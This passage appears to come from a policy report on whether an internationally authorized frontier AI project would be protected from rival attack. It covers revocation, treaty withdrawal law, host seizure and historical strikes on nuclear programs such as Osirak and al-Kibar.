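Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, permits Protective Actions without a prior finding. The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. With the conditions published, the owner would at least know how to end the attack. The promise not to retaliate is harder to believe, because it would also bind the country under attack.

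Revocation could leave a project in more danger than it faced before approval, whatever the law permits. In the model of the rival's choice, if the chance of hostile use went back from 3 to 10 percent, the left side would return to 41, against a cost of 10. If what the rival had learned from inspections also made an attack certain to succeed, the left side would be 82. A rival that had just caught the owner cheating would probably also put the chance of hostile use above the original 10 percent.

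An owner that expected an attack as soon as it lost its approval would have a strong reason to ignore a suspension and finish the system. To give it a reason to obey, the terms could require rivals to leave a suspended project alone for as long as inspectors confirmed that its chips were off, even if the members had voted to end the approval permanently. Rivals would find this promise easiest to keep before the dangerous training run, when switching off the chips would still stop the project. After the run, they could still suspect that a copy of the model was running somewhere else, even if the datacenter was shut down.

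## Whether an authorization outlasts a change of government

Any project that lasts four years or more will span an American presidential election, and the winner may dislike terms that a predecessor accepted. Rivals that give up their threats in return for those terms need to know whether the terms bind later administrations.

### The legal rule

Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty binds the states that are party to it, and they must perform it in good faith, so a change of government does not itself end the obligation. Article 27 prevents a new government from justifying a breach by citing domestic law, including any law it has just passed. Article 46 makes a narrow exception if the previous government plainly had no power to agree to the treaty.

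A government that wants to leave can do so as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent (Article 54). If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a government leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the government must give twelve months' notice. Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, would be hard to use after an election, because everyone can foresee that elections change governments. Scholars disagree about whether Article 62 works in practice at all, according to the law professor Laurence Helfer, cited in *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016).

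Leaving a treaty releases a state only from future duties. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, rights that arose before the exit remain in force unless the treaty provides otherwise, so partners who had paid for half of a datacenter would keep a legal claim to their share.

*Treaty Exit*, a teaching note from the University of Michigan's law school, points out that international law does not address how a state decides to leave a treaty. The other parties have to accept a notice signed by the head of state, even if the state's legislature objects.

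### How an American president can leave

Mulligan (2018) explains in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a study for the US Congress, that the procedure for withdrawing depends on the form of the agreement. In the American sense, a treaty requires a Senate vote, and well over 90 percent of the binding agreements the United States has made were not treaties in that sense.

| Form | Who approves it | Can a president leave alone? |
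|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, then the president | Presidents do, but the courts have never settled whether they may |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Congress, by ordinary law | Disputed, mainly if Congress approved the agreement after the president made it |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes |
| Political commitment | The president | Yes, at any time, because it is not legally binding |

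The Obama administration treated the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment, so President Trump could probably leave it without asking Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal*.

A UN Security Council mandate would be the hardest authorization for a new US president to withdraw from formally. It would rest on the UN Charter, which the Senate approved in 1945 and which has no exit clause, so the president could not withdraw without trying to leave the UN. The president could, however, stop obeying the mandate and veto the Council's response.

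In the nineteenth century, presidents ended treaties together with Congress or the Senate. Presidents began ending them alone around 1900, and this later became normal. The State Department counted 23 treaties that presidents terminated between 1980 and 2002.

The Supreme Court left the question open in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter had given notice that he was ending a defense treaty with Taiwan, and 25 members of Congress, led by Senator Barry Goldwater, sued to stop him. A trial judge ruled for them, holding that the president shared this power with Congress. An appeals court reversed the ruling, largely because the treaty's exit clause did not restrict who could use it. The Supreme Court then ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought Congress and the president should resolve the dispute themselves. A fifth,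 Lewis Powell, thought it was too early for a ruling because the Senate had not yet formally opposed the president. Only William Brennan addressed whether Carter had the power to end the treaty, and he relied on the president's power to recognize foreign governments, which would not obviously extend to a treaty on AI.

Nobody knows how a court would rule if a president left a treaty against the declared will of Congress. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* gives the mainstream view that a president may leave if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has limited it. But according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026), the law professor Harold Koh argued in 2018 that presidents have no general authority to leave agreements on their own.

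Congress can also force the United States to leave an agreement over the president's objection. In 1986 it overrode President Reagan's veto and required his administration to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa, which it did. Even a rival that trusted the president would therefore have to consider whether Congress might force a withdrawal.

A later president may be able to rejoin a treaty that a predecessor left. Just Security argues that the Senate's original consent remains valid, so rejoining would need no new vote. However, Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, describe both leaving and rejoining as a legal gray zone. For an AI project, rejoining after four years might be too late, because the AI system could be finished by then.

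### China and Britain

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify or end important treaties. The Communist Party controls the committee, so a vote there would hardly restrain leaders who had changed their minds. Instead of an election, China's partners have to worry about a succession, which has no fixed date.

A British government can usually leave a treaty without a vote in Parliament. But in 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needed an Act of Parliament before it could start leaving the European Union, because leaving would remove rights that Parliament had made part of domestic law. A government that wanted to bind its successors to an AI agreement could write the terms into a statute, although a new majority could repeal it.

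### How often states leave

Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified multilateral treaties more than 74,000 times and unilaterally left them only 572 times. This is encouraging, but most of those treaties required much less of states than an AI authorization would, and few kept a government from gaining military dominance.

The terms of exit vary widely. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves, according to Huikuri (2023). The four months' notice that Finke recommends would be shorter than most of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) analyzed in *Exit, No Exit*.

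The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a closer comparison, because it restricted a technology that might have freed one superpower from fear of the other's retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defenses small. The treaty lasted through six changes of US president, and Russia took over the Soviet side when the Soviet Union broke up. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later, as its exit clause allowed. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, but Mulligan reports that a judge dismissed the case without deciding whether Bush had the power to withdraw. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake and abandoned another arms treaty that had never taken effect, but it did not threaten to attack. It could hold back because it still had thousands of warheads that no planned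 defense could stop, an assurance that a state would lack if it expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it.

The United States has been leaving international organizations and agreements much more often. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered it out of the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. A year later he ordered withdrawal from 66 more bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), includes the UN Register of Conventional Arms and the International Law Commission, which drafted the Vienna Convention. In September 2026 the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel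 in latest shift*, 2026).

Climate policy is the clearest case of reversal from one government to the next. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, later left, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026, according to Harvard Law School. Its commitment to the 1992 UN climate convention was more durable. The Senate approved the convention without opposition, and the United States has been a member for more than three decades. But it gave notice of withdrawal on February 27, 2026, and will cease to be a member a year later, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026).

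These exits are weaker evidence about security agreements. The January list does not include the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a government loses very little by leaving a forum on cotton or highway research. But a government can stop cooperating before it leaves. Just Security notes that in 2025, while still a member of the climate convention, the United States skipped key meetings and failed to submit a mandatory emissions report. A frontier project's partners might likewise lose their access long before any formal notice of withdrawal.

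### A new government in a minor member or a rival

A project with many members is likely to lose at least one. If each of nine members had a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one would leave within five years would be about 90 percent. Past rates of exit are far lower, but a great power can raise them. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad announced within a year that they would leave the International Criminal Court. *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (Quell, 2026) reports that the United States was sanctioning the court's staff at the time and said it would welcome more departures.

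The project could continue without a minor member, but each departure would change which members could block which actions. In Forethought's plan, any six of the nine founders could combine their parts of the key to unlock a stored copy of the model. If four founders left with their parts, the other five could not unlock it, so the members would need to issue new parts after every exit. The host might also encourage departures, because each would leave one fewer founder with a shutdown switch.

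A new government in a rival state is more dangerous, because the exemption depends on what that government believes. In the model of the rival's choice, a rival that put the chance of hostile use at 3 percent left the project alone. A successor that put it at 4 percent would attack even if the project hadn't changed, since the left side of the inequality would rise from 5.3 to 10.4, above the attack's cost of 10. The new leaders would also inherit what their inspectors had learned about where the critical machines were.

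The owner would still have its project and could respond by offering more access or protecting its sites better. But if the change of government happens in the host state, the other members may lose the project.

### When the host seizes the project

Suppose nine governments have built an AI project together under a treaty, with half of its chips in the host country. In the third year, the host country elects a government that campaigned against the treaty's terms. Without withdrawing from the treaty, the new government sends the foreign engineers home, posts soldiers at the datacenters and disconnects the shutdown switches.

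The partners would have a strong legal case but few ways to enforce it. They could suspend their own duties toward the host and pursue compensation, perhaps for years. Iran had this experience as a partner in Eurodif, the French enrichment consortium. The shah's government lent about $1 billion to the venture and acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent. After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government canceled its purchases, then quarreled with France over the money and the uranium. The two countries settled in 1991. Iran got money back but never received any enriched uranium. The government had changed in the partner country, not the host, but the host still had the plant throughout the dispute.

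A rival would fear hostile use as well as lost money. If the seizure returned the chance of hostile use to 10 percent and ended the rival's benefits, the left side of the model would be 50, compared with 41 in the starting case, before any authorization. The rival would then attack if it had at least a 10 percent chance of success. Once the host had trained the system and hidden copies of it, the chance of success might well be lower than that, and the rival would hold back because it could no longer do anything useful.

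The host therefore gains most by waiting to seize the project, while the rival gains most by acting early. An American president takes office about eleven weeks after the election. If the winner had promised to take over the project, those weeks would be an obvious time for the rival to sabotage it, while foreign staff were still in the building and the outgoing government was still keeping its word. Fearon's commitment problem would then arise before the new government had broken any promise.

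The government that signed the terms could also carry out a seizure. But a successor would find one easier to justify, since it never made the promise and could say that voters had rejected it.

### What could restrain a new government

A **notice period** gives the other members time to react, but the departing government could use it to finish the project. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example needed about 290 days to reach Forethought's threshold of 10^27 operations, so a host could give twelve months' notice and complete such a run before it left. Work should therefore stop as soon as a member gives notice, and inspectors should confirm that the chips stay off until the members agree on what happens next. This rule would not restrain a government that withdraws without notice.

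**Assets held abroad** are harder for the host to seize. Scher and colleagues suggest moving key infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew, though a third country's government could change too. If partners held half of the chips and a working copy of the model, the two sides would be equal after the host seized the rest, but perhaps not for long. Under the most pessimistic version of Fearon's calculation, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of capabilities, the partners would have reason to fight if they expected the host's share of the chips to pass about 57 percent. A host that started with 100,000 of the 200,000 chips would reach that share by adding only about 31,000.

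Divided control has the advantage of not depending on who won the election. A chip that needs a fresh license from several governments will stop working without it, whoever is president. But Ansari's estimates imply that such chips would not be in wide use for five years or more, which is longer than a presidential term. Switches and guarded sites could exist sooner, but a hostile government could spend its first months in office secretly learning how to defeat them.

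Domestic legislation would make a formal exit harder. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an Act of Congress. If a president tried to leave an AI agreement despite a similar law, the two branches would be in open conflict, as they were not in *Goldwater v. Carter*, though judges might still leave the dispute to politicians. The law would not stop a president from staying in the agreement and ignoring it, or a new Congress that agreed with the president from allowing the exit.

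The treaty itself could support such a law through an exit clause that makes a withdrawal notice valid only if the withdrawing state's legislature has approved it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention requires a state to leave on the treaty's own terms, so a president's signature alone would no longer be enough under international law either. This requirement would be easy to add, and it would give the partners warning, because a legislature usually has to debate in public.

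### Article XV of the Scher draft

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement between the United States and China has the strictest exit clause. The agreement would have no end date, but Article XV would let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give the agreement's technical body twelve months' notice and, during that time, help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. This includes handing over or permanently disabling its chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than sixteen H100 chips.

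Scher and colleagues took the wording on extraordinary events from earlier arms control agreements. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year's notice of withdrawal. They acknowledge that the certification goes beyond what they could readily find in past treaties, but they include it because they hold that no state, inside or outside the agreement, can be allowed to build superintelligence.

A government seems to have little reason to leave in compliance with Article XV, because it would end up with far less AI than members, who may keep using existing systems in monitored datacenters. A government that left to build superintelligence would have to break the rules, so the clause would be useful mainly for warning the other members. If the host refused to give inspectors its chips, the other members would know within days that it was violating the article.

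After that, the draft relies on force, because members may still take Protective Actions, including military strikes, against a state that has left. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former member. It faced UN sanctions for its nuclear test after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they concede that the sanctions did not stop its program. The legal basis for strikes is also doubtful. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a rule that allows no exceptions, and many lawyers regard the ban on aggressive force as such a rule.

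Article XV would also have to change to cover an authorized frontier project. Scher and colleagues wrote it on the assumption that no member is allowed to train a dangerous model. A host that had already trained one with every member's permission could give up all its large clusters and still keep a copy of the weights, and inspectors could not certify that it had deleted them. Certification would have to begin before the dangerous training run, and the members would have to divide the weights among themselves from the start.

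### Changes without an election

Policy can also change under the same leader. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force on all kinds of AI (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19, the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

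Within about two months, Trump went from dismissing the risk to saying that it needed managing, though he still opposed strong rules. A rival might welcome this change, because a president who takes the risk seriously has more reason to accept foreign inspectors and shared switches. But the same president could return to the earlier view just as quickly, with no election beforehand to give the rival warning.

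A clause requiring a review after every change of government would have missed all of this. A rival would learn more from the project itself: whether its engineers still had passes to the control room, whether inspectors' reports still arrived on time, and whether the shutdown switch still worked when tested.

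## Whether international approval has protected programs from attack

In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Governments also planned raids they never carried out. Some of the targets had international inspectors on site, while others were secret, so the record gives some idea of whether approval prevents attacks.

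These programs are an imperfect test because hardly any of them had an authorization in the full sense. At best, most had the general acceptance that comes with joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and allowing IAEA inspections.

### Attacks from 1941 to 2000

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a state as having seriously considered a strike if its leaders authorized one that never happened, asked another government to help with one, or argued for one in private. They then tested statistically which features of the two states were associated with strikes and with serious consideration of them.

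The risk was higher if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target state had a highly autocratic government, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. For violent conflict, Fuhrmann and Kreps report a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and researchers who reran the original data and code in 2020 got the same result. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past violence almost certainly matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

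The most important result for authorization is Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers, and that concern about international condemnation did not appear to either. States accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. In the model of the rival's choice, this is a rival whose possible loss is so large that making those consequences worse has little effect. But approval might also work in ways other than through fear of condemnation, and we cannot infer from this result whether a rival would keep its own promise to leave a program alone.

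Treaty membership has given programs little protection either. Iraq, Iran and Syria all belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when other states bombed their nuclear sites. Pakistan, India and South Africa were outside it when rivals considered attacking them, and none of those attacks took place. Membership probably doesn't make an attack more likely, since nearly every state belongs to the treaty and most members have never alarmed anyone, but it clearly did not deter states that were already alarmed.

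Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012). They thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with Iran. Israel did have such a history by the time it attacked in June 2025. According to the Washington Institute, it had carried out airstrikes on Iranian air defenses in April and October 2024. The attack therefore fits their theory that a history of open war makes strikes more likely, though it fits their forecast less well.

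The 2010 data leave out cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, the methods an AI project's rivals could use most easily. In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig widens the definition to include them and finds no major increase in the use of force against nuclear programs since the first atomic bombs, though she sees early signs of a trend.

### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Iraq's Osirak reactor had about as much international approval as an ordinary nuclear project could expect in 1981. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes, Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was under IAEA safeguards. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, before it had started operating. Israel claimed self-defense, saying Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs. Prime Minister Menachem Begin added that Israel could not have waited, because attacking a working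 reactor would have covered Baghdad in radiation.

On June 19 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn Israel's attack. *Resolution 487 (1981)* calls the raid a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole system of safeguards. It also says Iraq is entitled to "appropriate redress" and calls on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under inspection. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel never opened its main nuclear site at Dimona to the IAEA. The United States briefly withheld four fighter jets from Israel. When other governments wanted to suspend Israel from the IAEA, the United States threatened to review its policy toward the agency, and the proposal failed.

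The resolution notes that, according to the IAEA, safeguards at Iraq's facilities had been "satisfactorily applied to date". This did not address Israel's fear of what Iraq would do with the reactor later. Fuhrmann adds that long rivalries lead governments to assume the worst, and that Iraq's hostile statements about Israel added to Israel's suspicion.

The raid also benefited Israel despite the condemnation. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program any further afterward. An approved project's main supplier may likewise decide after an attack that rebuilding is too much trouble, even if it thinks the attack was wrong.

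In September 2007 Israel destroyed another reactor, at al-Kibar in Syria. Syria had been building it in secret with North Korean help, in breach of its duty to declare such work to the IAEA. This time very few governments protested. Syria complained to the UN about an intrusion into its airspace, said there had been no damage, and then bulldozed the site. The Security Council did not discuss the attack, even after American officials described the reactor publicly in April 2008.

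Israel's raids on Osirak and al-Kibar are the closest thing in the record to a controlled comparison. In each, Israel bombed a single reactor that was not yet running, but Osirak had been declared and inspected and al-Kibar had not. Approval greatly affected what other governments said afterwards, but apparently had very little effect on Israel's decision. Two cases under different prime ministers, 26 years apart, can't prove this, though they are consistent with the statistics.

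### Bushehr and the Gulf War

An attack on an internationally approved program may not even be condemned. Between 1984 and 1988, Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished nuclear power plant at Bushehr at least seven times. The plant was a civilian project started by West German companies, and Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran had also won support at the IAEA for a resolution against strikes on nuclear installations. But the Security Council was trying to end the Iran-Iraq War as a whole, and did not condemn the raids.

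Iraq was meanwhile still campaigning against Israel over Osirak. At a conference of the treaty's members in 1985, it proposed a text condemning the Israeli raid, and Iran wanted the same text to mention the Iraqi raids. The members attached both positions to the final document as separate statements. The response to an attack therefore depended a good deal on the victim's allies and on other events at the time. The same might be true if a rival attacked an approved AI project, especially during a wider war.

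The Council's authority has also helped attackers. In 1991, during a war the Council had authorized to free Kuwait, the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites, including the research center where Osirak had stood. The US government argued that the mandate covered these targets. Fuhrmann describes another strike in January 1993, when the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors.

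### Protecting only approved facilities

Diplomats in Geneva tried from 1980 to 1993 to write a general ban on attacking nuclear facilities, as part of a proposed treaty on radiological weapons. They could not agree on which facilities to protect. Pakistan and most developing countries wanted to cover all of them, because a ban that covered only some might seem to permit attacks on the rest. Sweden and the Netherlands worried that such a broad ban would shield weapons programs. Japan suggested protecting only facilities under IAEA safeguards, but the talks ended without a treaty.

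Japan's proposal would have made protection depend on a form of international approval, much as an authorization for an AI project would. Pakistan's objection also applies to AI authorization, which might make attacks on unapproved projects easier to justify.

Article 56 of the first 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking a nuclear power station if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. But it has exceptions for stations that support military operations, and neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol. The rule is meant to protect the people living nearby, so it applies whether or not the plant has international approval. A bombed datacenter would release nothing comparable, so the owner of an AI project could not rely on a similar rule.

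### Why the United States left China alone

China's nuclear program in the early 1960s had no international approval. The IAEA did not inspect it, and the government in Beijing did not hold China's seat at the United Nations. The United States spent several years considering an attack on the program but then let China test a bomb.

In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the debate in Washington from declassified documents. President Kennedy was alarmed enough to wonder aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2001), a research institute, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Secretary of Defense a list of options in April 1963, ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes. Later that year officials became more interested in covert methods,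 including a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

Several things then weakened the case for an attack. Robert Johnson, an analyst at the State Department, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. He also warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying every plant, that China could rebuild, and that the political damage would be heavy and lasting. American intelligence was poor, and analysts expected a plutonium bomb when China was making one from enriched uranium. Washington repeatedly approached the Soviet Union about joint action, but the Soviets were not interested. President Lyndon Johnson also faced an election in November 1964.

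On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's advisers opposed unprovoked military action by the United States alone, though they still hoped for joint action with Moscow. China tested its bomb a month later. In the model's terms, the State Department's analysis lowered the loss Washington expected from a Chinese bomb, weak intelligence lowered the chance that an attack would work, and Soviet refusal gave the United States more to lose by attacking. The threat faded without any authorization because the United States no longer thought an attack was worth it.

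### Attackers that asked for help

The Soviet refusal is part of a wider pattern. In several cases that Fuhrmann describes, a worried government asked another to join or carry out an attack.

| Who asked | Whom it asked | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1960s | Soviet Union | China's program | Moscow refused, and there was no attack |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | United States | A South African enrichment plant | Washington did not agree, and there was no attack |
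| Israel, 1977 | Iran | Iraq's program | Iran was not interested; Israel attacked alone in 1981 |
| Libya, 1981 | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Israel's Dimona site | Neither was interested, and there was no attack |
| Israel, 2007 | United States | Syria's reactor | President Bush refused; Israel attacked alone |

An authorization could make refusals of this kind more likely, because states would find it awkward to help destroy a project they had approved. This might protect the project from a rival that was unable to act alone or unwilling to take the risk alone. It would offer less protection against a rival like Israel, which had the aircraft and felt that its survival was at stake. China, Russia and the United States could all sabotage a foreign AI project without assistance.

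Bush's refusal to bomb Syria also complicates the finding that condemnation doesn't matter. He wrote in his memoir that bombing without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Indira and Rajiv Gandhi both considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and one reason India gave for not attacking was that "the international community would condemn us". Fuhrmann takes such worries seriously, but concedes that many of the factors related to the drawbacks of attacking were statistically insignificant in his work with Kreps.

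Condemnation may well restrain governments that feel only moderately threatened. In 2007 it helped restrain the United States from bombing Syria's reactor, but it did not restrain Israel. A Syrian bomb would have been a serious problem for the United States, while Israel saw it as a threat to its existence. An AI project that some governments saw as a threat to their existence, and others as a lesser problem, would have only a partial exemption.

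### India and Pakistan's promise

The best precedent for a promise to leave a feared program alone is an agreement between India and Pakistan that involves no international body. On December 31, 1988, the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Neither may take, or encourage others to take, any direct or indirect action aimed at destroying or damaging them. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other site with nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. The two governments have exchanged lists of their sites every January 1 since 1992.

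The agreement did not require India or Pakistan to approve of the other's program or accept inspectors. It does not distinguish between civilian and military plants, so it avoided the argument that blocked the talks in Geneva. Each country had something to lose if the promise failed, because Pakistani officials had also considered striking Indian installations in 1984, according to Fuhrmann.

The formal agreement seems to have mattered more than goodwill. Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, had already agreed verbally in December 1985 not to attack each other's facilities, but Gandhi was still interested in a raid on Kahuta in 1986 and 1987. The written agreement has outlasted many changes of government, a limited war in 1999 and several later crises.

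The agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities faced its hardest test in May 2025, when the two countries exchanged air and missile strikes for four days. India hit Pakistani air bases, including one at Sargodha, close to the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan is widely believed to store nuclear material. Rumors spread that India had also struck the hills, but the Indian air force denied it, and the IAEA said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The two governments exchanged their lists of nuclear facilities again on January 1, 2026, as usual. As far as is publicly known, the agreement held, though the fighting came very close to sites it may cover.

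India and Pakistan have a treaty that bans attacks on each other's reactors, but both have nuclear weapons and would have had strong reasons to avoid such attacks without it. This makes it hard to separate the treaty's effect from the fear of retaliation. The treaty probably helps a little, because commanders know which sites to avoid and an accidental strike is less likely. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone has a similar ban, but no member has had much reason to break it.

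An AI version of the agreement would be fairly simple if the United States and China both had large projects. Each would list its main datacenters and promise not to damage the other's. It would work less well for a single exclusive project in one country, since the rival would have no comparable site to protect.

### Retaliation

The United States and China, the most likely owners of a frontier AI project, have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate, which Iraq, Iran and Syria did not have when their facilities were raided. Those weapons could protect datacenters from missiles better than any international vote, but they have not stopped every government from considering or attempting an attack. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, when Israel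 was already widely believed to have the bomb, but missed by a long way.

Some states hope that a program able to produce nuclear weapons will deter attack even before it has produced any. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* distinguishes three ways this might work. An attack might push the state into building a bomb, the state might build one and strike back later, or the attacker might be unsure whether the state is still unarmed. Each depends on at least part of the program surviving the first attack.

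Capabilities like these can also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent, as *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains in a study of Iran from 2023 to mid-2025. Iran at first regarded its program as a source of leverage, because its enemies might fear that pressure would lead it to build a bomb. The attacks of June 2025 showed that this could fail badly. Similarly, the owner of an AI project close to a decisive result might threaten to finish quickly if anyone interfered, but a rival that believed the threat would have a reason to act first.

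The threat of retaliation also works best against visible attacks. A government is very unlikely to launch nuclear missiles over a corrupted training run. Nuclear-armed states with AI projects would therefore still have reason to seek a promise that covers sabotage, though they would have to trust rivals to keep it even when breaking it would go undetected.

### What Council approval does for American presidents

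Researchers have measured the effect of Security Council approval more directly in American public opinion. A president's approval rating often rises when the United States confronts another country, which political scientists call a rally. In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter (2004) compared rallies across all American disputes from 1945 to 2001 that involved the threat, display or use of force. They found that Council support increased the rally by as much as nine points, after allowing for many other influences. Other UN actions and the support of regional organizations had no significant effect.

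An online survey experiment described on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international relations, also found that UN endorsement increases Americans' support for using force, even among Republicans, who might be expected to distrust the UN. So the Council's approval affects opinion in at least one powerful country.

However, this is only indirect evidence about exemption because the Council was supporting the state that wanted to use force, as in the cases Voeten and Thompson discuss. An American president who attacked an approved Chinese project would presumably not get the extra nine points, and might lose more. But the comparison was between disputes with and without the Council's support, so it doesn't show what voters would do if their president defied a Council decision.

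The rally effect might also be absent where it is most needed. Covert sabotage produces no rally because the public does not hear about it, at least not officially. Leaders in Beijing and Moscow do not depend on approval ratings the way an American president does.

### Programs that frighten nobody

Even if rivals attacked approved nuclear programs much less often than unapproved ones, that would not show that approval protected them. Governments approve harmless programs more readily than alarming ones, and rivals have little reason to attack harmless programs.

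Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are harmless and 20 are alarming, and that rivals attack 1 percent of the harmless ones and 20 percent of the alarming ones, whether or not they have approval. If 76 of the harmless programs and 4 of the alarming ones win approval, rivals will on average attack about 2 percent of the approved programs and 16 percent of the unapproved ones.

| | Harmless | Alarming | Expected attacks | Share attacked |
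|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 76 | 4 | 1.56 | 2 percent |
| Not approved | 4 | 16 | 3.24 | 16 percent |

Approval seems to cut the risk of attack by a factor of eight, although it has no effect. Many of the programs that have been inspected and not attacked, such as Canada's or Sweden's, probably belong in the first box. Fuhrmann notes that Algeria, by contrast, may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel, but Israel did not attack it, partly because the two had never fought a major war. Israel held back more because of how it saw Algeria than because of any international approval.

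The bias can also make approval look less protective than it is, because some approved programs may have started with a higher risk of attack. Diplomats spend most of their effort on the programs that worry people, so a negotiated approval may go to a program that was already in danger. A state that secretly wants a bomb may also join the Non-Proliferation Treaty to obtain foreign technology.

Comparing the same program before and after approval avoids part of the problem, though other things change at the same time. It also matters whether the program's rivals approved. Israel never consented to Osirak, and Pakistan never consented to the trade waiver for India. The quiet period under the Iran nuclear deal is a fairer test because the United States, one of the rivals that feared Iran's program, had agreed to the terms, although Israel had not.
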